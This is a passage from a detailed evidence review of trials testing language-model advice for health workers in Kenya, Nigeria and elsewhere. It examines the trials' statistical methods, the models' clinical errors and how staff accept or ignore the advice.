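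The two results differ because the arms drew patients from different mixes of clinics and officers. The trial randomised officers in blocks. Penda had balanced the arms within each clinic for the earlier study, but Agweyu and colleagues do not describe doing so for the trial. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the main analysis saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

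This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker. The invented numbers below show how a tool that helps at each of two clinics can look harmful overall.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
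| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this bias.

Adjusting for clinical officers works differently, because each officer was in only one arm. Suppose three busy officers with AI Consult had many failures between them. They would count heavily in the raw total because they saw so many patients. One officer's patients tend to have similar results, and the statistical model accounts for this. It attributes those failures partly to the three officers instead of counting them as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about the tool.

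The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction with the method deserves caution. The published tables do not show failures by clinic and arm, so readers cannot see where the reversal comes from. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. This is weaker support than it seems, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most clinics would tend to favour the same arm.

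### The 254 excluded encounters

The main analysis covers 9,347 of the 9,691 patients. The researchers lost contact with 90 (61 in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm) and excluded another 254. They give conflicting explanations for these exclusions.

In the results, Agweyu and colleagues write that they excluded the 254 patients because protocol departures made it uncertain which arm they belonged to. The flow diagram lists them as patients who saw several clinical officers from the same arm, 130 with AI Consult and 124 without. If so, their arm was not in doubt. The diagram has a separate entry for patients who saw officers from both arms, 306 people who were removed at an earlier stage. The methods section gives a third account, in which patients treated by an officer from the wrong arm stayed in the main analysis and were excluded only from a secondary, "per-protocol" analysis.

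Subtracting the withdrawals, the patients lost to follow-up and the 254 from each arm gives exactly the totals in the main analysis, so the main analysis did exclude the 254, as the flow diagram shows. The per-protocol analysis has the same number of patients in the AI arm and only 33 fewer in the control arm, so the 254 can't account for the difference between the two analyses.

The exclusions probably did not change the conclusion, because they were almost equal between the arms and, at a 2% failure rate, would add about five failures to the existing 196. But patients who see several officers may be sicker than average, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report the excluded patients' outcomes. Publishing the main result with these patients included would show whether excluding them changed it.

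### Better records, similar outcomes

The six family physicians on the trial's panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Those from officers with AI Consult scored higher on all three measures:

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio for a better rating | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

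These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. They agree with the 2025 study, although the scores came from a different panel, which OpenAI did not choose. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been grading the model's writing as well as the officer's decisions.

Other results suggest that the improvement in the records did not always mean better care for patients. Officers with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. They diagnosed acute malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed, compared with 36% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. In both arms, only about one in twenty adults whose records showed a risk of diabetes had a test. Prescribing for fever was also similar in the two arms. Officers fully followed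 the advice in only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed.

The 33 serious adverse events were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers judged that AI Consult had caused none of them. In a comparison added after the trial, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without had died or been admitted to hospital. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but with so few events the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a near doubling of risk.

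The tool took much less time than in the earlier study. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms, and the typical difference was no more than a minute, according to the statistical test. Patients were equally satisfied, and 95% of those surveyed thought the visit was the right length.

### "Safe but no benefit shown" or "too small to detect a modest benefit"?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days". The second half of that conclusion fairly describes the result, and the trial makes a large benefit unlikely. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and a halving lies just outside the interval they found.

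The trial found no sign of harm, but it cannot establish that the tool is safe. If the reviewers were right that the tool caused no serious event among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600, or 250 serious events a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues caution that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety, and they did not define in advance how much extra harm would be unacceptable.

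The other reading is that AI Consult helped a little and the trial was too small to show it. The adjusted estimate, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, fits this. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control arm's rate was 2%, as their plan had assumed. The problem was that they had planned for a much bigger effect.

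A real benefit might not have shown up for two reasons. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. A better diagnosis may also matter only months later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Had she missed it, he might well have seemed fine on day 14.

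Return visits are also an imperfect sign of bad care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given medicines that doctors judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients may be satisfied with an antibiotic even when they did not need it.

The control officers also had experience with the tool. Many had presumably used the button version, and if the trial's random assignment was independent of the earlier one, about half had just spent up to 11 weeks with the automatic check. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests that they were learning from it. If what they learned lasted, the trial compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who had already learned something from it.

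These arguments give reasons why there could be a benefit, but no evidence that there is one. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that AI Consult improved records, probably improved some decisions, and had at most a small effect on patients over two weeks. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but that would not be enough if officers still ignored the advice or did not test patients at risk of diabetes.

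### How far the results apply to a rural dispensary

Penda's clinics are private, urban and well organised. They have laboratories and pharmacies on site, an electronic record system dating from 2017, regular audits, and technical staff who could fix the alerts when they became slow. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in places with lower standards of care, because there are more mistakes to catch. That is plausible, but the tool can only catch mistakes that appear in an electronic record, so a nurse who writes in a paper register would get no check. Even with a computer, she might not have a blood count to reveal the anaemia in OpenAI's example, or a specialist within reach for Njeri's patient.

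The trial's patients also differed from those a dispensary sees. The trial left out people who came for vaccinations, weight checks or routine antenatal care, which are a large part of a dispensary's work. It also excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, so it offers little evidence about the emergencies in which a dispensary nurse most needs advice. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55.

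The findings about how people use advice should transfer better than the error rates. Penda's clinicians used an automatic check more than one that required pressing a button, and they acted on it more often after coaching. A county health department could reasonably plan for both. But everyone who used the tool in the trial was a clinical officer, trained to diagnose and prescribe. A nurse or a community health extension worker might gain more from the same advice but also find it harder to tell when it is wrong.

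## Does AI advice help health workers with less training?

The best evidence so far, from a study in Kano, northern Nigeria, suggests that AI advice helps very little (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). In the study, 21 community health extension workers (CHEWs) wrote treatment plans before and after reading a language model's advice. They liked the tool and often changed their plans, but physicians who examined the same patients saw almost no improvement. Researchers have registered or begun other studies with CHEWs, nurses and village doctors, but no results appear to be public yet.

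### Two plans for each patient

The study ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025 at two private outpatient clinics. CHEWs see most patients at one clinic and physicians see most at the other, whose laboratory serves both. During the study, every enrolled patient saw a CHEW first and then a physician.

The CHEW took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan in the electronic record. No test results were available yet, so the plan could be conditional, such as giving an antimalarial only if the malaria test was positive. The software sent the note to the model, which returned comments. The CHEW then revised the plan, using whatever advice seemed right.

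The CHEW carried out neither plan. A physician separately saw, diagnosed and treated the patient. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician read the CHEW's two plans, labelled A and B in random order, without being told which was written after the model's advice. The physician noted the errors in each plan and estimated how much healthy life the patient would have lost under it.

This design can detect smaller effects than the Kenyan trial of AI Consult could. Both plans concern the same patient and come from the same CHEW, so differences in illness or skill can't explain a difference between them.

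Because of a software error, physicians always read the unassisted plan first during the first four weeks. They tended to judge the first plan more harshly, so Abaluck and colleagues discarded the ratings from those weeks. That left 491 of the 660 patients, and the published ratings cover 450 of these. Comparisons that don't depend on a physician's opinion, such as those with laboratory results, use all 660.

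### What the physicians saw

After reading the model's advice, the CHEWs changed the tests they wanted for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescription for 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. All 19 who completed a final survey wanted to use such a tool again.

The physicians' ratings were much less encouraging. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

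| Physician's judgement | Unassisted plans | Change after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any error in the treatment plan | 64.2% | -0.9 points |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | -1.8 points |
| Raises the risk of permanent harm or death | 8.6% | -0.9 points |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 points |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | -2.5 points* |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 points |
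| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | -2.2 points* |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2* |

For every 40 patients, the advice led to about one fewer plan with a missing medicine and about one extra test of little use. The 95% interval for the change in the share of plans with any error runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two. If the advice had corrected even one in ten of the faulty plans, the study would probably have detected it.

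In 51% of cases the physicians expected the same harm from both plans. In the rest, they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one. Many of the CHEWs' changes therefore made the plan worse in the physicians' view. One reason is that CHEWs followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that the physician's own plan supported.

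The advice may have prevented some of the worst errors. Abaluck and colleagues report that the share of plans in roughly the worst 5% for expected harm fell by 1.1 percentage points, although their table gives 0.9. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. A larger study should test for this effect, because a tool that prevented only rare, serious errors could still be worth having.

### What the laboratory tests added

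Physicians make mistakes too, so the researchers also used laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Staff asked everyone about symptoms of malaria, women and girls aged seven or over about symptoms of urinary infection, and adults about symptoms of anaemia. They offered a test to anyone with symptoms whose physician had not already ordered one. The table shows how many patients the CHEWs and physicians would have tested, split by result. "Negative" includes people with no relevant symptoms, whom staff did not test.

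| Condition and result | Patients | CHEW, unassisted | CHEW, assisted | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria, positive | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria, negative | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection, positive | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection, negative | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia, positive | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia, negative | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, yet the CHEWs wanted to test more than half the patients for it. After seeing the advice, they dropped the test for 22 patients who did not have malaria and for one who did. In that one case, the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the CHEW deleted the test and kept the antimalarial.

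The advice led to 24 additional anaemia tests with known results, and only one was positive. Abaluck and colleagues take this as a sign that the model chose the wrong patients, since 11% of those screened had anaemia. That may be right, but 24 tests are too few to be sure. If the model had picked patients at random, the chance of finding at most one case would still have been about one in four.

The extra urine tests may have been worthwhile. The advice led to 15 more tests, one of which found an infection. At 50 cents each, the tests cost $7.50 in total, although this leaves out the patients' time and the risk of unnecessary antibiotics.

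The physicians were an imperfect standard too. They ordered fewer than half as many malaria tests as the CHEWs, but would have missed six of the 15 people with malaria, compared with two for the unassisted CHEWs. They also missed 45 of the 49 people with anaemia. They saw all the test results before rating the plans, so these misses should not have distorted their ratings. No laboratory test checked their judgement about other conditions, such as a bad back or a chest infection.

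Better testing matters only if it leads to better treatment. Before the advice, CHEWs would have given the wrong treatment, or failed to give the right one, in 7.4% of the cases checked across the three conditions. The advice lowered this by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Treatment had limited room to improve because most CHEWs had already made it conditional on a positive test.

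### Why academic reviewers saw a large gain

Three academic doctors in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two of them reading each case. Like the on-site physicians, they did not know which plan was assisted. They had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, but they never met the patients.

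| Judgement of the same 59 patients | Academics: unassisted plans | Academics: change | On-site physicians: unassisted plans | On-site physicians: change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | 63.4% | -15.8 points | 93.2% | -3.6 points |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | -12.5 points | 90.5% | -5.0 points |
| Long-term harm | 20.1% | -8.4 points | 47.1% | -6.5 points |

All three changes the academics found are statistically significant, but none of those the on-site physicians found are. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. This selection helps explain why the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of these plans, but not why the two groups disagreed about the effect of the advice for the same patients.

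Chance may explain part of the difference between the groups. With so few patients, the on-site physicians' result for any error is compatible with a fall of up to 13 percentage points. But the groups also disagreed about which plan would do less harm. The academics chose the assisted plan 25 percentage points more often than the unassisted one, while the on-site physicians chose the unassisted plan slightly more often.

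When Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases, the disagreement seemed to be mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In an example from their paper, a CHEW recorded a blood pressure of 163/107 in a woman with a painful leg joint and planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model recommended measuring the pressure again and, if it was still high, treating it before starting the naproxen.

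To a doctor reading the record, the revised plan looks clearly better because the first plan did nothing about high blood pressure, which causes strokes and heart disease over many years. A doctor who has met the woman may also know that she came about her leg, that pain might have pushed up the reading, or that she is unlikely to buy tablets every month. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the on-site physicians may have thought treatment would not solve the immediate problem, was not the patient's priority, or would not work.

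The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and address it only when there were signs of a severe heart condition. Much of the gain that the academics saw therefore seems to come from advice that went against these instructions. If the on-site physicians shared the priorities in the instructions, they would have given this advice little credit.

The academics may still have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues describe the gains as improvements in "long-term risk management", which a physician dealing with the patient's immediate complaint could undervalue. The two groups differed both in training and in whether they had met the patient, so the study can't show which difference explains their disagreement. Asking the on-site physicians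 to review records of patients they had not met would help to separate the two explanations.

### What this means for studies that rely on records

Most of the good news about AI Consult, from both Korom and colleagues and Agweyu and colleagues, also came from doctors who read records.

The reviewer and the model use the same record, so both lack any information it omits. If a health worker never asks an anaemic woman whether she is tired, neither will detect a problem with the note. The Kano academics had a second doctor's notes to help them spot such omissions, but they still saw a much larger benefit than the doctors who had met the patients did.

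A better score from record review is therefore weak evidence of better care unless something outside the record supports it, such as a laboratory test, a second examination or the patient's recovery. Penda's improvements may still be real, since Penda used a different model, checked the record automatically and coached its staff.

Ratings by physicians who have met the patient also have weaknesses. The Kano physicians who were willing to guess which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. They gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results. The Kano physicians also agreed with the academics about short-term harm barely more often than expected by chance. A study with two on-site physicians for each patient would show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors.

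### Was the test fair to the tool?

In 77% of visits, the CHEW would normally have referred the patient to a physician, but the study required a full treatment plan anyway. The 64% error rate therefore probably overstates how often CHEWs make errors with the patients they would normally treat themselves.

It is less clear that this hid a benefit from the advice. The model had more errors to correct with difficult patients, and CHEWs in understaffed public clinics may have to treat such patients with no physician on site. But the model might be more reliable with simple cases. Separate results for the 23% of patients whom CHEWs would have kept could help resolve this, but Abaluck and colleagues do not report them.

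The CHEWs also knew that nobody would receive the treatment they planned, which could have made them less careful or more willing to accept doubtful advice. They had no patient asking for an antibiotic and no reason to sell more medicines, so the study may understate how much unnecessary treatment CHEWs give in practice. It can't show whether patients would have recovered faster, because the physicians treated everyone.

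Another objection is that the researchers used a general-purpose model without adapting it to medicine. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that they did this deliberately, because an off-the-shelf model is easier to spread across countries, many of which have no medical records to train one on. It also resembles what health workers get when they consult a chatbot privately.

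The model's instructions listed the tests available at the clinic, ruled out imaging and included rules for treating malaria, typhoid and anaemia. But the model gave only one reply, and the CHEW could not ask a follow-up question. The CHEWs did not get the sustained coaching that seemed to help at Penda.

The model was also old. The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists it as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. The page for the study's data and code lists GPT-4 instead, but the registration is more specific and so more likely to be right. Running the same 660 notes through a current model would be a cheap way to measure how much better its advice is.

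Better notes would improve the model's advice only modestly. The researchers replaced each CHEW's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the CHEW's plan, and asked the model for advice again. The number of medicine and test recommendations per patient that moved the plan towards the physician's rose from 0.86 to 0.98, while the number that moved it away fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Judged by the physician's standard, the model still gave nearly as much unhelpful advice as helpful advice.

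Sautmann and colleagues add two reasons for caution in applying the results elsewhere. The CHEWs at these clinics were better trained than average, so less skilled workers might gain more, or might accept more bad advice. The study also took place outside the malaria season. Advice to test fewer people for malaria does little harm when only 15 of 575 patients have it, but could be dangerous during that season.

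In the World Bank version, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one older model and two private clinics. Munnee and colleagues in Lagos report a more encouraging result for CHEWs, but it came from written questions, so it doesn't show that CHEWs treat patients better with a model's help.

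### Studies that have not yet reported

A second Nigerian study tests a telephone service called CHEWA (Community Health Extension Worker Assistant). A CHEW calls a free number from a basic mobile phone, asks a question aloud and hears the model's answer, without needing an internet connection. According to PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), CHEWs in an earlier study in southern Nigeria achieved good results when they could consult a physician by telephone, so the new study tests whether a model could do a similar job.

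Recruitment began on 26 June 2025. According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), 100 CHEWs in Kano and Oyo states would use the service for about 3,000 patient encounters. Medical experts review the transcripts the same day. If they find unsafe advice, they call the CHEW and arrange to correct the patient's treatment. This protects patients, but their outcomes will reflect both the model and the expert review, and a district running the service on its own would not have that review.

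Menon and colleagues have published only a protocol for their study of referrals by community health workers (CHWs) in Rwanda. They planned to have 100 CHWs record 800 consultations on their phones, half in a district where many CHWs already use a rule-based app and half in one where they use paper. Software would transcribe the recordings and translate them from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 would then decide whether to refer the patient, list five possible diagnoses and suggest a plan. Panels of three general practitioners would judge whether the CHW and the model each made the right referral decision.

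The CHWs never see the model's output, so the study can show whether GPT-4 makes better referral decisions than CHWs do, but not whether its advice would improve their decisions. In the main comparison, the panel judges each decision from the transcript alone, which is the weakness that the Kano study exposed. A second comparison also uses what happened to the patient after five or 14 days, which should reveal some problems that the CHW never asked about. The study excludes emergencies, so it won't test the referrals in which a mistake is most dangerous. Menon and colleagues expected results in late 2025.

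A pilot in India compares a nurse using a model with a physician working without one. Clinical Trials Finder's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* describes a plan to enrol 672 adults with common complaints such as fever, diabetes or breathlessness. Each patient sees both the nurse and the physician, in random order, and assessors score recordings of the two consultations. The trial started in January 2026 and was due to finish in July. It has no group of nurses working without the model, so if the nurses do as well as the physicians, the result will not show whether the model helped or the nurses were already good enough.

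*MAM-AI* (2026), an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, has been tested only on benchmark questions. The paper describes the lack of a field study with these intended users as the most important gap in its evidence.

Two Chinese trials involve rural doctors, many of whom have limited formal training. Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* describes a trial of 240 doctors that compares using a model, after training in how to use it, with ordinary ways of looking things up. It had not started recruiting by mid-July 2026.

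The other study is larger and better suited to measuring care. In *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, Lin and Yuan (2026) plan to randomise all 140 villages in one mountainous county in Guizhou province. Village doctors in half of them will receive training and an AI health app from the technology company Ant Group. In half of the villages whose doctors receive the app, the researchers will also encourage residents to use it themselves.

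Lin and Yuan will send unannounced standardised patients to the clinics. These are people trained to present a particular illness in the same way each time. The researchers therefore know the correct diagnosis in advance and can find out what the doctor asked, examined and prescribed without relying on the doctor's notes. They also plan to take the app away from some doctors for a time to see whether any improvement lasts. The trial is due to run until September 2028.

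## What mistakes do the models make, and do staff catch them?

AI Consult and the tool in the Kano study both leave the final decision to the health worker. This protects patients from a model's mistakes only if the worker notices them. Studies so far suggest that health workers catch some mistakes, miss others and ignore a lot of good advice.

### Mistakes in 1,469 patient records

The fullest account of errors in daily use comes from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when clinicians still pressed a button to get GPT-4o's comments. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits. For each visit, a doctor compared the clinician's first note, the model's reply and the final note.

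The doctors found hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically false content, in 50 replies (3.4%).

| Kind of hallucination | Replies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread abbreviation or medicine name | 14 | "FGC", short for "fair general condition", became "female genital circumcision" |
| Contradiction of the note | 8 | The reply stated that there were no signs of dehydration, but the note did not mention hydration |
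| Misread measurement | 8 | The reply flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres |
| Too little detail from the reviewer to classify | 20 | |

A clinician who wrote "FGC" can easily spot the first mistake. The invented finding about dehydration is more dangerous because it reads as though someone had examined the patient for it.

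Bad recommendations were more common than hallucinations. The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%), and rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most frequent problems were inappropriate medicines (54 replies) and failure to mention a critical diagnosis (37). Seventeen replies gave a wrong diagnosis and six a wrong or unsafe dose. In one reply with a serious gap in its reasoning, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, although a pregnancy outside the womb can cause that pain and can be fatal.

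The doctors also rated 1,455 of the 1,469 replies as fully or mostly in line with Kenyan guidelines. At least 101 of the 115 harmful replies must have been among those 1,455, so a developer who checks only for agreement with guidelines will miss most of the harmful advice.

The clinicians' own first notes were much worse than the model's replies. The doctors had safety concerns about 547 of the notes (37%), and in 137 the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. Some of those notes were probably unfinished, since clinicians could press the button at any point in the visit. Even so, a tool that gives harmful advice in 8% of visits could make care safer overall, depending on which advice clinicians follow. Penda's quality team checked later records and found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

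These rates apply to GPT-4o and to the longest of the four kinds of reply that clinicians could request. Most clinicians preferred a one-paragraph summary. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, clinicians used the long reply alone in fewer than 9% of the visits in which they consulted the tool. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. A shorter reply might contain fewer mistakes or leave out more information.

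### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful outputs but only 22% of the helpful ones. If that is right, human oversight screened out a larger share of the helpful advice than of the harmful advice.

Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of 115 records and partly adopted it in 42, for a total of 67, or 58%.

The safety review does not show how it calculated the 22%, but the figure matches 118 out of the 538 records in which the first note already put the patient at some risk. In those 118, the clinician reduced the risk after reading the model's advice, fully in 67 records and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes all 118 as full reductions.) In the other 420, the clinician carried on with the risky plan, but the model had given explicit, helpful guidance in only 362 of them. A fairer calculation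 leaves out the 58 records where the clinician had no such guidance to follow, which gives 118 out of 480, or 25%.

That correction leaves most of the gap. A bigger problem is that doing nothing counts differently in the two percentages. Suppose a clinician has prescribed an antibiotic for a viral cold. If the model objects and she changes nothing, she has ignored helpful advice. If the model approves the antibiotic and she changes nothing, the harmful advice appears in the final note, so she seems to have followed it. A clinician who never read the replies would be counted as following 0% of the objections and 100% of the approvals. Clinicians made no change in response to the model in 62% of visits, so the effect could be large.

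A later audit suggests that it did. It covered the harms that reviewers had rated as major and found that many were matters of judgement. Most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note, rather than new harmful suggestions. One reviewer gave 10 of the 37 major ratings.

Even if all 37 major harms were endorsements of existing errors and all 37 reached the final note, a rough calculation suggests that the asymmetry would remain. Excluding them leaves 30 of the 78 minor harms, or 38%, which is still higher than 25%. But the audit did not cover the minor harms, and if many of those were endorsements too, the gap could disappear. The team has published the reviewers' scores, so another researcher could count how many of the 115 harmful replies followed a note that was already unsafe.

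The review shows that clinicians often let harmful advice into the final note, but not that they found it more persuasive than good advice. In absolute numbers, the tool did more good than harm. Clinicians reduced an existing risk in 118 records, while harmful advice reached the final note in 67.

### What officers did with red alerts

In the 2025 trial of the automatic version, Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Eleven of those 42 were plainly unsafe. The 4.2% can't be compared directly with the 7.8% in the safety review, because the panel used a different scale and looked only at the most serious warnings.

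Clinical officers followed the advice fully after 195 alerts, partly after 573 and not at all after 232. The panel judged only 284 of these 1,000 responses clinically justified. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been partial, because officers followed the advice fully or not at all after only 427 alerts. So a large part of the problem was that officers acted on only some of a sound warning. For example, an officer might take a missing blood pressure reading but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

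One possible reason is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them properly. Penda had this problem during development. Korom and colleagues describe an early version in which a clinician who was still typing could get a red alert about an earlier part of the record. Dismissing it made the software check the unfinished section, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The engineers fixed this by stopping dismissals from triggering the check.

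The trial did not record why officers held back, so alert fatigue is only one possible reason. An officer may also have disagreed with the advice, run out of time or known that the patient couldn't pay for another test.

The panel's review also can't show how often the software gave a green tick to a dangerous plan, because it covered only red alerts. This matters because an officer can reject a bad warning, but when a warning is missing, the software doesn't prompt her to reconsider her plan, and the tick may even reassure her.

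### Choosing between good and bad advice in Kano

The Kano study allows a more direct test of whether health workers can tell good advice from bad. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient to the community health extension worker's plan. Abaluck and colleagues sorted these changes by whether they would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. About 53% would have moved it closer and 35% further away; the rest had no clear effect.

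If the CHEWs were good at filtering, they would have followed most of the first group and few of the second. The percentages below are calculated from the study's averages.

| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care advice, such as drinking fluids | 34% | 11% |
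| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

The CHEWs were fairly good at rejecting poor care advice and had some success rejecting poor advice about medicines, but they followed good and bad recommendations for laboratory tests almost equally often. This may be because a CHEW can judge from experience whether advice about fluids makes sense, but has to know how likely an infection is to decide who needs a urine test.

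These figures are approximate for two reasons. GPT-5 sorted the recommendations and decided whether the CHEW had followed each one, and the physician's plan, which served as the standard, was sometimes wrong. Errors from either source would make the CHEWs' responses to good and bad advice look more alike, so the CHEWs may have chosen somewhat better than the table suggests.

The researchers had trained staff to treat the model's comments as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. Yet staff reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits. In the final survey, 10 of 18 respondents said that it had made errors, so staff had noticed more than they reported. Reporting an error meant writing an explanation, which probably discouraged them.

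Feedback at Penda was also uninformative. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians rated 31% of the replies from the button version, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. The doctors who reviewed records from the same period found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the long replies, so a clinic that relies on its staff to report bad advice will miss most of it.

### When researchers planted errors

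People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias. This is hard to measure in a clinic because researchers first have to establish which advice was wrong. In an experiment, they can insert the errors themselves, so they already know which advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

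Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points (-26.6 to -10.0) |

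If these scores average all six cases, and the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in those three. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. The advice was wrong in half of all cases, far more often than clinicians saw at Penda. Doctors who see many errors may become suspicious, so rare errors in a usually reliable tool could be harder to catch.

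A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared Pakistani doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Both groups had trained in using AI, and 58 doctors finished the study. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so they must have rejected or overlooked some of its good answers.

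Together, the trials suggest that doctors benefit greatly from a good model, but lose some of that benefit by overriding correct advice and make errors by following wrong advice. Only telling them to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

Less experienced staff seem more vulnerable to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when the advice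 is hard to check.

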